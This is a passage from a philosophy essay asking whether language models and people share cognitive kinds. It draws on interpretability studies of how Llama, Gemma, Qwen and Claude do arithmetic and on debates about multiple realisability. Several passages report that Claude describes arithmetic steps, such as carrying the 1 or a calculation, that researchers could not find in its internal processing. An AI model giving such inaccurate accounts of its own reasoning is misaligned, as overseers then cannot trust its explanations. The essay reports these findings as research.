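Feucht and colleagues were mainly interested in questions such as which month is six months after August. This is modular addition with months as labels, and Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle. It could therefore answer by adding angles on a circle with 12 positions, as the small network does on a circle with 113.

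Instead, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. To show this, the researchers took the model's internal state while it was answering a question about months and inserted it into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the ordinary sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never gave a month. The 28 neurons that matter for ordinary addition include nearly all those that matter for months, weekdays and hours.

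In this respect the language model is closer to a person than to the small network, which never represents the ordinary sum. Llama distinguishes 14 from 2, so it shares the person's two-stage procedure of adding first and then wrapping round. But it carries out the first stage with waves, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how it does the second, so it may not subtract 12. McClamrock's layers allow two systems to run the same algorithm at one layer and different ones beneath it, and Llama and a person are a real case of this.

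The experiment also shows that a model can add correctly and still give the wrong answer. Llama often fails when the total goes past the end of the year, as with twenty months after October. When the researchers took its internal state from questions it had got wrong and inserted it into an addition problem, Llama gave the correct ordinary sum 63% of the time, so the addition was often right and the conversion to a month went wrong. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that models can be right for the wrong reasons, and that a failure may come from something other than the ability being tested.

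*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reports that each of three Llama-3 models also used a common set of neurons for problems written in symbols, words and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, copying those neurons' activity from the successful attempt to the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The copied activity may already have contained the answer, so the corrections are weak evidence about what caused the failures. The overlap in neurons is better evidence that findings about a model's addition in one format will often hold in another.

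### Newer models and longer sums

The helix is less prominent in at least one newer model. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 4 12B on addition and subtraction problems, given as text or as pictures of text. It identified 22 directions in the model's internal state that largely controlled the model's answer. The 11 that most resembled sines and cosines accounted for only 23% of the effect, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B. Even two language models that give the same answers may therefore represent numbers quite differently.

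In Gemma, the directions found for text worked only partly for pictures, and vice versa. Reusing one format's directions in the other recovered 53.2% of the effect when the operation stayed the same. This rose to 91.4% after the researchers rotated and rescaled one set of directions to match the other. The distances between numbers form much the same pattern in both formats, but the pattern is oriented differently.

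Gemma also writes its answers one digit at a time, from left to right. Juan and colleagues tested whether it had already worked out the rest of the number when it wrote the first digit. For pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, they swapped the part of the model's state that represents the number but doesn't affect the digit being written. The model still wrote the 5, and in 77.6% of cases it then wrote the second digit of the swapped-in number. So the model had usually worked out the second digit by the time it wrote the first. Someone using the school method works out the units digit before the tens digit.

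Longer sums are harder to write from left to right, because the first digit may depend on carries from every column to its right. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They found that the model represents the carry as a continuous quantity, which it then turns into a whole number.

In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5. The last two columns come to 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the carry is 1 and the first digit of the answer is 6. A small error in the estimate of 1.51 would not change the carry. But if the last two columns came to 199, a slight overestimate would raise the carry to 2 and make the first digit too large by one. The model's mistakes were concentrated near the points where the carry changes, as Wen and colleagues predicted.

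A pupil who forgets a carry is also off by one in that column, but has no particular reason to forget more often at 199 than at 151. The size of the errors therefore wouldn't distinguish the model from the pupil, so we would have to compare which problems each gets wrong.

### Written steps and calculators

The models in these experiments answered without writing out their working, and Juan and colleagues switched off Gemma's "thinking mode" to ensure this. In ordinary use, a model can write out steps first, as reasoning models do. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report in *Understanding Large Language Models* that this improves performance on various tasks involving logic.

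Writing out the steps changes the algorithm because the model processes its own earlier text when it produces the next word. If Claude writes that 6 + 9 is 15 and that it is carrying the 1, the written 1 can help determine the tens digit. Claude's claim that it carried the 1, which was false when it answered at once, could then be true.

A model's written steps show how it reached an answer only if the answer depended on them, which it doesn't always do. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the square root of 0.64, it wrote out its reasoning, and they found a matching intermediate step, the square root of 64, inside the model. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that they could find no trace of.

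A model connected to a calculator can instead write a request containing 36, 59 and a plus sign, receive 95, and copy it into its answer. The model then chooses the operation and the numbers, but the calculator does the adding.

| How the model answers 36 + 59 | How it gets 95 | Who or what else uses this method |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Combines an estimate with a last digit | Perhaps some people, though not by the school method |
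| With written steps | Adds the units, carries 1 and adds the tens | A pupil working on paper |
| With a calculator | Passes the numbers to another program | A person using a calculator |

If sharing a cognitive kind requires sharing an algorithm, Claude shares a kind with the pupil when it relies on written steps but not when it answers at once. This criterion therefore classifies episodes of processing rather than whole systems, and whether Claude adds as people do can vary even for the same sum.

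This is a problem if the kind is a capacity, because we say that a person can add even while asleep, and we don't say that they have a new capacity each time they change method. It is not a problem if the kind is a process, such as carrying, since a process happens on particular occasions.

Someone who favours the algorithmic level could respond by comparing repertoires, meaning all the methods a system has and the conditions under which it uses each. This would let us classify whole systems again, but an adult who had never learned to use an abacus would then differ in kind from one who had. Connecting a model to a calculator would also change its kind without changing any of its weights. One could exclude outside help, but it would then be unclear whether to exclude writing, which is a pupil's aid to memory and a language model's normal output.

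Looking for a lower layer that stays the same on every occasion doesn't help, because we would learn nothing specific about addition from a match there. Keller and Eisenmann point out that a transformer always turns input into output by a well-defined series of matrix multiplications. In that sense, Claude uses one algorithm whether it is answering a sum at once, writing out a carry or composing a poem.

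### Do people use a mixture too?

Beckmann and Queloz credit some networks with principled understanding, but they think language models differ from people by using a mixture of mechanisms in parallel. Some of these are crude. A model may repeat a passage it has memorised, use statistics about which words tend to follow others, or rely on a superficial pattern that usually goes with the right answer. More sophisticated mechanisms develop alongside the crude ones without replacing them. The small adding network, by contrast, lost most of its stored answers during training.

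Beckmann and Queloz argue that this mixture of mechanisms affects how far we should trust a model, since one correct answer may come from a general rule and the next from a superficial pattern. They recommend asking which mechanisms perform a given task instead of ranking language models as a class. This fits the conclusion that an algorithmic criterion applies to individual episodes.

Ashcraft and Krause reported that people also mix recall, counting and working from known sums, so variety alone doesn't separate models from people. Someone might find 8 + 7 by recalling that 7 + 7 is 14 and adding 1. They might find 36 + 59 by adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1 to get 95.

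Human methods vary in quality too. Some of Beilock and DeCaro's students used shortcuts that were less reliable than the full procedure. These shortcuts are quite similar to the heuristics in Llama3-8B, some of which also depend on whether a number is even.

The models may be unusual in running their mechanisms at the same time on the same sum. Claude estimates the total while it works out the last digit, and Llama's groups of neurons calculate several remainders at once in a single layer. In most of the evidence about people, they choose a method for a problem or use several methods one after another. A person who gets 95 for 36 + 59 can check that it is a little under 100 and that 6 and 9 give a final 5, but normally does so after reaching the answer.

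Even this difference is uncertain, because researchers have studied people and models in different ways. They can record and switch off individual neurons in a model, while studies of human arithmetic rely mainly on reports, response times and errors. Those methods are best at revealing steps that are slow or that people can describe. If people also make a quick estimate alongside the steps they report, the studies could easily have missed it. Claude, for example, said that it carried the 1 when asked how it added 36 and 59, but researchers found a different method when they examined its internal activity.

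## Can a difference in hardware or architecture make a different kind?

A pupil who adds 36 and 59 uses a brain, while Claude runs on computer chips. Most philosophers of mind think this difference alone can't stop the two from sharing a cognitive kind, because they accept that one kind of mental state can occur in very different physical systems. Critics have attacked this view for decades, and two of their arguments also raise doubts about whether one cognitive kind can include different algorithms.

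### Pain and money

In 1967, Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that every type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state. If pain were a type of brain state, every creature that feels pain would have to be capable of that state. Putnam was certain that octopuses feel pain, but their brains are very different from ours, so it seemed unlikely that all creatures in pain share one physical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out his argument in three steps:

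1. At least some kinds of mental state can occur in physically different kinds of system.
2. A kind of mental state that can do so is not identical to any one of those physical kinds.
3. So at least some kinds of mental state are not identical to any one physical kind.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to other sciences, such as economics. According to Gresham's law, people tend to spend bad money and keep good money. Money can change hands as shell beads, dollar bills or a signed cheque. Fodor accepted that every exchange is a physical event, but he thought a physical description covering all of them would be "wildly disjunctive", a list of alternatives with little in common. Economists can still generalise about these exchanges because Gresham's law doesn't depend on their being physically alike.

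In a psychological example from Pylyshyn, a pedestrian in the United States sees a car accident, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict that the next digit will be 1. A physiologist who followed only the nerve signals and muscle movements would miss the general pattern, because people can learn the number and notice an emergency in many physically different ways.

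If Putnam and Fodor are right, running on chips doesn't disqualify an AI system from having a human capacity. But their argument doesn't show that any AI system has one, since Putnam assumed that octopuses and people share pain. Khalidi also accepts multiple realisation, but its critics doubt that many of the usual examples are genuine.

### Coarse minds and fine brains

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, think these examples seem convincing because philosophers describe minds coarsely and brains finely. If hunger is whatever makes an animal look for food, people and octopuses both have it. But they look for different foods in different ways, so a finer description would distinguish human hunger from octopus hunger. Neuroscientists often treat different brains as alike. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann compared the brains of 55 species of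 mammal and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. Bechtel and Mundale argue that if we describe minds and brains equally finely, a difference in one will usually go with a difference in the other.

The same mismatch is easy to make with the adding network and a person. "Both add modulo 113" is a coarse description of what they do, while "one combines cosines and the other carries digits" is a fine description of how they do it. A finer description of what they do would include the fact that only the person can handle the number 168. A coarser description of how they do it would be that both use a rule instead of storing every answer. However, there is no obvious way to tell when a description of a function is exactly as fine as a description of a mechanism, so the advice is more useful for catching careless comparisons than for settling whether two systems share a kind.

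It is also harder to apply to AI than to animals. McGrath and Russin (2024) point out in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* that if a "brain area" can include part of an artificial neural network, we must be identifying it by its function alone. If the prefrontal cortex is whatever part of a system controls its planning and attention, a computer could have one, but the prefrontal cortex would itself be multiply realised. The theory that mental states are brain states could then be kept only by defining brain states by their function.

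### Jade

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), Jaegwon Kim granted multiple realisation but argued that if mental kinds have very different physical realisers, they are not scientific kinds.

His example was jade, which is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose every piece of jade ever examined was green, but all of them turned out to be jadeite. We would have good reason to expect the next piece of jadeite to be green, but no evidence about the color of nephrite. "Jade is green" therefore doesn't support projection from observed cases to new ones, as a law should. Ned Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, gives a medical version. If ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis, it has also helped 50,000 people who have "arthritis or lupus", but this is no evidence that it helps people with lupus.

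Kim thought pain might be like jade, which is really two different minerals. Suppose psychologists find that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. If this happens because of how human brains are wired, we have no reason to expect it of Martians whose brains are wired differently. There could then be a science of human pain and another of Martian pain, but no science of pain in general. Kim argued that scientific kinds group things by causal powers, and that each instance of a mental state has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it. It follows that instances with causally different realisers must belong to different kinds.

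Block replies that different realisers are often less different than Kim supposes. Laws of nature limit the ways to make a thinker or an eye. Teacups can think in Disney films, but a real thinker needs much more structure than a teacup has. Evolution, learning and deliberate design favour similar solutions within those limits.

We can therefore expect some properties to carry over to systems with different realisers. Block's example is Roger Shepard's work on generalisation. Someone who likes a new fruit will probably try another like it, and the probability falls roughly exponentially as the psychological difference between the two increases. Shepard found the same curve in studies as different as pigeons' perception of colour and people's perception of Morse code, and showed that, under some simple assumptions, a good engineer would build it into a creature. Other properties come from the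 details of a particular realisation. Some pilots in unpressurised planes during the Second World War felt the pain of old dental work again. Block would not expect this in creatures whose pain has a different physical basis, unless they and we shared an ancestor that had it. He concludes that belonging to a kind is a matter of degree, and that a kind can support some projections much better than others.

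### Shapiro's dilemma

Lawrence Shapiro (2000) questioned whether the usual examples show one kind realised in different ways. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one differ physically, but both metals are rigid enough to do the same job in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he draws a dilemma from this. If two systems share the properties that matter to a function, they aren't different realisations of it. If they don't share them, few interesting laws will hold of both systems, so there is little reason to call them one kind. Shapiro describes the laws that do hold of both, such as that all mousetraps can catch mice, as "numbingly dull".

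Moving the trained network from one make of chip to another is like changing a corkscrew from steel to aluminium. If both chips carry out the same additions and multiplications, they don't differ in any way that matters to modular addition. By Shapiro's standard, the move wouldn't even produce a new realisation, let alone a new cognitive kind.

The second half of the dilemma is less secure. Ken Aizawa points to cases in which one difference between realisers makes up for another. For example, a long wire can have the same electrical resistance as a shorter one of the same metal if it is thicker. The wires differ in length and thickness, which both affect resistance, but the laws relating resistance to current and voltage apply to both wires, and those laws are not dull.

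In their later work together, Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book*, allow that genuine cases exist and give four conditions for them:

1. The two things belong to the same kind in one scientific classification.
2. They belong to different kinds in another.
3. The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that put them together in the first.
4. The relevant difference between them is distinct from the ordinary variation among members of the shared kind.

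Two corkscrews with handles of different colours fail the third condition, because colour doesn't affect how they pull corks. Handle length does, but a small difference in length is ordinary variation among corkscrews, so it fails the fourth. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives a waiter's corkscrew and one with two levers as a pair that qualifies.

The conditions exclude some well-known cases, including one that looks like the same capacity in different brain tissue. Researchers rewired ferrets early in development so that signals from their eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, but not as well as normal ferrets, so the difference in their brains helped explain a difference in function. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that their hearing areas had developed some anatomical features of normal visual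 areas.

Other cases are harder to decide. Shapiro and Polger denied in 2012 that simple and compound eyes were a genuine case, but accepted them as one in their 2016 book. Khalidi relies on a similar comparison between insect and vertebrate eyes.

### Algorithms as realisers

Kim and Shapiro were writing about physical realisers. But several algorithms can compute one function, just as several machines can run one algorithm, so their arguments may also apply one level up. If they do, matching at the computational level is not enough for two systems to share a cognitive kind. Kim's argument, adapted to the network and a person using the taught method, becomes:

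1. A cognitive kind must support projections that don't simply follow from its definition.
2. Apart from facts that follow from the definition of modular addition, what holds of a system when it adds modulo 113 depends on its algorithm.
3. The trigonometric algorithm and the taught method are so different that a finding that depends on one gives no reason to expect the same of the other.
4. So adding modulo 113 is not a cognitive kind that includes both the network and the person.

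The third premise is plausible. The effects of carrying depend on digits, which the network doesn't have, and the tendency to confuse 13 with 29 depends on the network's frequencies, which people don't use.

The second premise is too strong, because some facts depend on what a system is for or how it learned. For example, the pupil and the network can both answer sums they never practised. This is partly because storing every answer would take a lot of memory, so both benefit from a rule. Block could count this as a similarity that learning produces despite different realisers. But it would be just as true of two systems that learned to multiply, so it is a fact about learning a rule rather than about adding.

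A shared purpose might support more specific projections, for example that both will guard against large errors. But nothing in this network's training made large errors worse than small ones. The adapted argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that this network and a person share an informative kind just because they give the same sums, but it doesn't show that computational kinds are impossible.

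Someone who thinks sharing an algorithm is enough to share a kind must also limit how far Kim's reasoning applies. A child and a mechanical cash register can both do column addition by the school method, although the child uses nerve cells and the register uses notched wheels. If different realisers always prevented projection, column addition wouldn't be a kind, nor would any other algorithm that runs on different hardware.

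That conclusion would go too far. The child and the register both take an extra step for each carry, because the step is part of the algorithm. Only the child is likely to forget a carry while thinking about something else. A shared algorithm therefore supports some projections across different hardware, and in this example it supports more of them than the shared function does across different algorithms.

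That comparison may not hold for every capacity. Block expects that a simple function, such as a pen's, can be carried out in many ways, and a complex one in fewer. Modular addition is simple enough to do with a lookup table, a set of waves or a column of digits. Two systems that both see or both use language may have to be more alike inside, so we could learn more about them from a shared function.

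Shapiro's dilemma can also be adapted:

1. Either the trigonometric algorithm and the taught method share the properties that make each of them work for addition modulo 113, or they do not.
2. If they do, they are not different realisations of that function.
3. If they do not, few informative generalisations hold of both, so there is little reason to group them as one kind.
4. So the network and the person are not an example of one informative kind with two algorithms as its realisers.

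This version is weaker than the adaptation of Kim's argument. The first premise leaves out the possibility that the methods share only some of the relevant properties. Both methods work because they represent numbers in a way that preserves the structure of addition, but they use different representations and combine them by different steps.

The third premise needs support from the case itself, since Aizawa's reply shows that it isn't true in general. Both methods give 13 for 55 + 71, which is a dull similarity. A more interesting one is that a single fault can spoil many sums in either method, but not in a complete table. For example, if a person misremembers 5 + 7 as 13, every sum with those digits in the same column is at risk.

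The network and the person may therefore belong to an informative kind that excludes the table, because every member would add by a rule and not just give the right answers. But as with answering new sums, much of what its members share would also be true of systems that multiply by a rule.

Polger and Shapiro's conditions give a more favourable result, at least for a restricted task.

| Condition | Waiter's and double-lever corkscrews | Network and person |
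|---|---|---|
| Same kind in one classification | Both remove corks | Both add modulo 113, if the network's labels have their usual meanings |
| Different kinds in another | One lever or two | Waves or digits |
| The difference helps explain the sameness | Each arrangement of levers pulls out a cork | Each method produces the right sum |
| More than ordinary variation within the kind | Yes | Yes for the 12,769 shared sums, but doubtful over a wider range |

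Over a wider range of numbers, the person and the network begin to resemble the rewired ferrets. The difference in method then helps explain why only the person can add larger numbers. Two networks that run the trigonometric algorithm with different frequencies are more like corkscrews with slightly different handles, since the frequencies affect the result but vary among networks of the same design.

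Passing the test on the shared sums doesn't answer Kim's objection, though. The first condition requires only that some scientific classification puts the two together, whereas their membership of a cognitive kind is supposed to tell us how much we can infer about one from the other.

### Implementation as evidence

Even if hardware doesn't determine a system's kind, studying it may help us find out what that kind is. McGrath and Russin distinguish two claims that people often treat as one. The first, ontological autonomy, is that psychological kinds are not identical to physical kinds. The second, methodological autonomy, is that psychologists can and should study the mind without studying its implementation. They accept that multiple realisation supports the first claim but deny that it supports the second.

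They illustrate the difference with chess. People can play with wooden pieces, coconuts in the sand or pictures on a screen, so a pawn is not identical to any particular kind of object. Someone who knows the rules can study strategy without caring what the pieces are made of. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching might notice that all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, and guess that they move in the same way. Coconuts might not provide this clue, but it can still help when it is available.

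Psychologists have to work out the rules a mind follows, and studying the brain can help. Bechtel and Mundale describe how damage to different parts of monkeys' brains led researchers to separate the processing of what an object looks like from the processing of where it is. They think behaviour alone would probably not have suggested this division. McGrath and Russin agree that such cases show the value of neuroscience, but don't think the cases refute multiple realisation. A fact about a brain can be evidence for a psychological theory even if other systems could realise the same psychology differently.

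McGrath and Russin make a similar reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), who argued that neural networks are at best "mere implementations" of systems that manipulate symbols by rules. On this view, a network might be impressive engineering, but psychologists could learn nothing about thought from it. McGrath and Russin answer that "not all implementation is 'mere'". If a language model produced grammatical sentences by building them out of nested phrases, much as linguists describe, this would support the linguists' theory. Researchers could also learn from the model which operations it uses and whether it had to start with them or could learn them.

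They think Fodor and Pylyshyn shift between two meanings of "implementation". In the strict sense, someone has already specified every step, as in the rules of chess, and the physical system just carries them out. Psychologists usually have only a looser idea, such as "executive function", and a network that implements it may show that the idea needs revising. We can call a network an implementation in this looser sense, but we can't assume that we have nothing new to learn from it.

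The adding network supports McGrath and Russin here. Nanda and colleagues learned about its algorithm from its weights and activity, but another system could use the same algorithm with different weights and activity.

Ontological autonomy is less secure than methodological openness. McGrath and Russin say that it requires further premises, including that a kind can't be identical to a long list of unrelated physical states. Kim objects that if such a list isn't a kind, a mental state that occurs exactly when something on the list occurs may not be a kind either. McGrath and Russin's case for using implementation as evidence doesn't depend on answering him.

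### Where architecture belongs

A transformer's architecture is the arrangement of its layers, attention heads and neurons, and the operations they perform. It is part of the program and can run on different chips, so it isn't hardware in Marr's sense. It isn't a complete algorithm either, because the same architecture can learn to memorise answers or to add angles, depending on its training data and settings.

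McGrath and Russin think people have spent too long debating whether neural networks belong to the implementation level or the algorithmic level, because networks can inform psychology either way. But the choice of level could settle by definition whether a network and a person share a cognitive kind. If sharing a kind requires the same algorithm and the whole architecture counts as part of the algorithm, no transformer can share a kind with a person, whatever it learns. If the architecture all counts as implementation instead, some differences in how systems compute will seem irrelevant when they are not.

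It is better to ask whether changing a particular feature would change the system's representations or the steps it takes. Replacing a chip need not change either. Changing the form of attention can, since it affects which circuit a network learns for modular addition. The number of layers limits how many steps a transformer can take in one pass, but a model that writes out its working can take more. Piccinini's separate level for architecture fits this well, because architecture limits which algorithms a system can run but doesn't determine which one it runs.

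Block describes a multiplier made of an adder, a component that subtracts 1 and a component that checks for zero. To multiply 3 by 4, it can add 3 to a running total and subtract 1 from 4 each time, stopping when the count reaches zero. This organisation determines the steps of the multiplication, so it belongs to the algorithm. The circuits inside the adder belong to the implementation if we are asking about multiplication, but if we ask how the adder works, they may carry out an algorithm of their own.

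The same distinction applies when Claude does arithmetic in written steps. At that layer it shares a pupil's algorithm despite having a different architecture, so we can expect both to need an extra step for each carry. Worry affects a pupil's borrowing through human working memory, so we can't expect it to affect Claude's in the same way.

By Pylyshyn's stricter standard, strong equivalence, the two still don't match, because their architectures provide different basic operations. A pupil may recall 6 + 9 in one step, while Claude passes the numbers through many layers to get 15. That makes them different in kind if sharing a kind requires strong equivalence, but not if it requires only the same written steps.

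## Does the deciding level depend on what the kind is meant to explain?

When Claude and a pupil write out the same arithmetic steps, the match supports inferences about carrying but not about the effects of worry. If matches generally support some inferences and not others, then the level that matters depends on what one wants to infer, and no single level decides whether an AI system and a person share a cognitive kind.

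In *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, the philosopher Paul Griffiths argues that a category is natural to the extent that it supports reliable predictions about its members, and only relative to some range of properties. Studying a goldfish reveals little about how a dog behaves, so "pet" is a poor category for research on animal behaviour, though it might still be a good one for a theory of domestication.

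### Seven inferences about adding

We can treat "adder" the same way. The table lists facts that someone might project between a person using the taught method and the network of Nanda and colleagues, along with the match that would justify each projection.

| Fact about one system | What must match | Why | Does it carry over here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives correct answers | Computational level: the function, over the same range | Every method that computes the function gives the same answers | Yes, for the 12,769 shared sums |
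| Its answers don't depend on the order of the numbers | Computational level: the function | This follows from the definition of modular addition | Yes |
| It makes certain typical errors | Algorithmic level, and sometimes the "why" at the computational level | Errors arise at particular steps, and a system may guard against costly ones | No |
| It takes longer on larger numbers | Algorithmic level, including the basic operations | Time depends on how many steps there are and how long each takes | No |
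| Damage has certain effects | Algorithmic and implementation levels | The effect depends on which parts carry out which steps | No |
| It learns in a certain way | The starting point, the teaching and the way of learning | Systems can reach the same method by different routes | No |
| It copes with a new modulus | Algorithmic level, unless the function already takes the modulus as an input | The steps must work for any modulus, not just one | No |

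The second row is only about answers. Whether order affects how the adding is done is a question about the algorithm, and at that level order may matter even for people. *Arithmetic on Your Phone* notes that some researchers have found that how long people take to multiply two numbers depends on which comes first, while others have found no such effect. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes a network that begins by adding together its lists of values for the two numbers, so 55 + 71 and 71 + 55 are identical from then on. A transformer receives the numbers in separate positions, so its design doesn't guarantee the same answer in both orders.

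People can also use commutativity to save effort. In *Spontaneous Usage of Different Shortcuts Based on the Commutativity Principle*, university students took less time per problem when they could reorder a sum to make a ten. For example, 4 + 7 + 6 is easier if you add 4 and 6 first. The adding network also gives the same answer whichever order the numbers come in, but it has no such shortcut.

Even among people, computing the same function isn't enough to share a cognitive kind. According to *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, Groen and Parkman found that when adding two numbers, first graders took about 410 milliseconds longer for each unit increase in the smaller number, compared with 20 for adults. Going from 8 + 2 to 8 + 5 would add about 1.2 seconds to a child's time and 0.06 to an adult's. Groen and Parkman concluded that the children counted up from the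 larger number and the adults recalled the answer. *Decade effects in mental addition* reports an effect of notation as well, with mixed Roman and Western numerals affecting how long people took over sums below ten.

A projection can also come out true by luck. People add ties, such as 3 + 3, faster than other sums. In Zhong and colleagues' formula for the Pizza, the right answer's score is highest when the two numbers are equal, because their midpoint is then as far from the centre as possible. Someone who expected ties to be easiest for a Pizza network because they are easiest for people would be right, but for no good reason. The formula gives the lowest scores to pairs that lie nearly opposite each other on several circles, and there is no reason to think people find those pairs hard.

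Predicting the effects of damage is the clearest case in which a shared algorithm is not enough. Griffiths, in *Evo-Devo Meets the Mind*, imagines a company with two identical mail servers, one for sales and one for accounts. If one fails, only that department loses its mail. If a second company ran the same software on a single server, a failure would cut off everyone. Both companies use the same algorithm, so predicting the effects of a failure requires knowing how each has arranged its servers.

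How a system learned doesn't depend on any of Marr's levels in the finished system. The adding network memorised its training sums long before it could do new ones, while a pupil who has just learned the rule can try it on a new sum straight away. If an engineer copied the trained weights into a second network, that network would have the same algorithm without having learned anything.

When the modulus changes, the person's procedure still works, but the network's angles do not. The network can reuse more of what it has learned for other operations with the same modulus. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that reusing the embedding from a network trained on addition helped networks learn 2a + b and 2a + 3b, which are hard to learn from scratch when training data are scarce. This is probably because doubling a number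 just doubles its angle.

The algorithmic level appears in the table more often than the others, but that doesn't make it the deciding level, because the count depends on which facts are listed. A till's function is enough for what a shopkeeper needs to know about it. In general, a match that extends to lower levels supports more projections, but fewer pairs of systems match that far down.

### The dispute about language models

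Claims about language can also concern different levels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for each. At the computational level, the claim is that a model can complete sentences grammatically. At the algorithmic level, the claim is that the model finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and then chooses the verb form. At the implementation level, the claim is that a particular set of neurons encodes whether the subject is singular or plural.

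A 2026 exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* was largely about how to get from the first type of claim to the others. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) proposed that language models can serve as "model systems", which researchers study to learn about human language. The journal published 25 commentaries and a reply.

Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, focus on how people process sentences. Many researchers explain a word's difficulty by its surprisal, or how unexpected the word is in its context. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Language models estimate these probabilities well, and their estimates predict reading times across many languages. But surprisal theory relates difficulty to probability without describing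 the steps a reader takes, so Nair and Phillips place it at the computational level.

They cite several findings that the models' probabilities don't explain well:

- How people respond when a sentence swaps who did what, as in "the customer served the waitress".
- Linguistic illusions, such as "more people have been to Paris than I have", which sounds fine until one tries to say what it means.
- How much people slow down on finding that they have misread a sentence's structure, as many do at the last word of "the horse raced past the barn fell".

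Nair and Phillips conclude that psycholinguists still need theories of the mental steps, though language models could supply one component of them. They also cite a warning example from the 1960s, when researchers tried to explain how difficult whole sentences are by counting grammatical transformations. That theory produced some lasting results but failed as a general account.

Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, doubts that language models are good models of human language processing at any of Marr's levels. His main argument about algorithms is against convergence, the idea that systems solving the same hard problem tend to arrive at similar mechanisms. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Programs can also compute the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before) in different ways.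 A program that works forwards reaches the thirtieth number with 28 additions. A simple recursive program, which recalculates the two previous numbers every time it needs them, takes 832,039. We therefore can't predict how long either program will take just from knowing that both give the right answer.

Resnik also imagines two aliens who arrive on Earth, read nearly everything ever written, and become superb conversationalists. He sees no reason to expect that what happens in their heads would correspond to what happens in ours. He points out that medical researchers choose an animal because they already know it shares the relevant mechanism with people. They use mice rather than ferrets to study tumours because mice share cancer-related genetic pathways with us, and ferrets rather than mice to study influenza because ferrets have lungs similar to ours.

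In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald agree that researchers must state which level a claim concerns and that convergence might not happen, but they expect more convergence than Resnik does. They point to parallels between artificial networks and the brain's visual system, and to networks of different designs that develop similar representations. Resnik argues that vision is a poor comparison because language breaks down into very distinct subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald answer that much of the evidence suggests people process sounds, grammar and meaning together.

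Futrell and Mahowald also rely on experiments in which researchers change a language model's internal states. The effects on the model's output suggest that it represents the hierarchical sentence structure that linguists describe, and some of these representations are common to several languages. This is better evidence about algorithms than fluent conversation is, because it comes from looking at the mechanism, but it doesn't show that models build those structures by the same steps as people. Futrell and Mahowald say that the models' analyses of sentences can be wrong and don't always generalise as people's do.

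They reply that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal if some easily studied sharks turned up, because the sharks would make them question their assumptions about what catching prey requires. This is true, but it doesn't answer Resnik's objection to projection. The dolphins would be learning from a contrast, which doesn't require supposing that the two animals work alike. The adding network is useful in the same way, because it shows that modular addition doesn't require carrying.

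Resnik, Nair and Phillips are therefore right that a match at the computational level doesn't justify conclusions about algorithms, though it can suggest hypotheses worth testing, as Futrell and Mahowald say. Block expects complex functions to have fewer possible solutions than simple ones. If so, the adding network is only weak evidence against convergence in language.

The exchange also covered learning. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue that language models often learn "impossible" languages as easily as real ones. These have rules that no human language seems to use, such as always putting "not" after the third word. Futrell and Mahowald reply that one of the main studies found every impossible version of English harder for a model to learn than English itself. They add that in a 2003 experiment, people learned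 an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Even if Bowers and Mitchell were right, their argument would mainly affect projections about learning, because a finished model might still represent sentences as people do.

### Broad and narrow kinds

One response is to keep both the broad kind and the narrow one. The network and the person would both be adders, but only the network would be a trigonometric adder. Khalidi takes a similar approach to bird and aeroplane wings in *The Individuation of Cognitive Kinds*.

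This does more than rename the dispute if we can use it to decide how far to project a finding. Biologists who discover something about how a cat makes milk may extend it to other mammals but not to fish, although cats and fish are both vertebrates. Similarly, we can extend a finding to all adders if it depends only on the function they compute, but only to trigonometric adders if it depends on their use of angles. Kim worries that a kind with very different realisers won't support projection. On this view, we would ask whether that is so for each finding separately.

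Some of the dispute is about words. Suppose two people agree on every row of the table, but one says the network has the same capacity as a person and the other says it has a different capacity. They agree about what each system will do. They could still disagree about whether the broad kind supports any informative projections of its own, which is an empirical question.

The systems that researchers have studied also don't all fit neatly into nested groups. Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by finding the ordinary sum first, as a person might, but it uses waves to do so, as the small network does. It belongs with the person if we group systems by whether they find the ordinary sum first, and with the network if we group them by whether they use waves, and neither group contains the other. Animal species fit into a tree because they descended from common ancestors, but methods of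 adding don't have to, because a system can combine features of several methods.

### Kinds by ancestry

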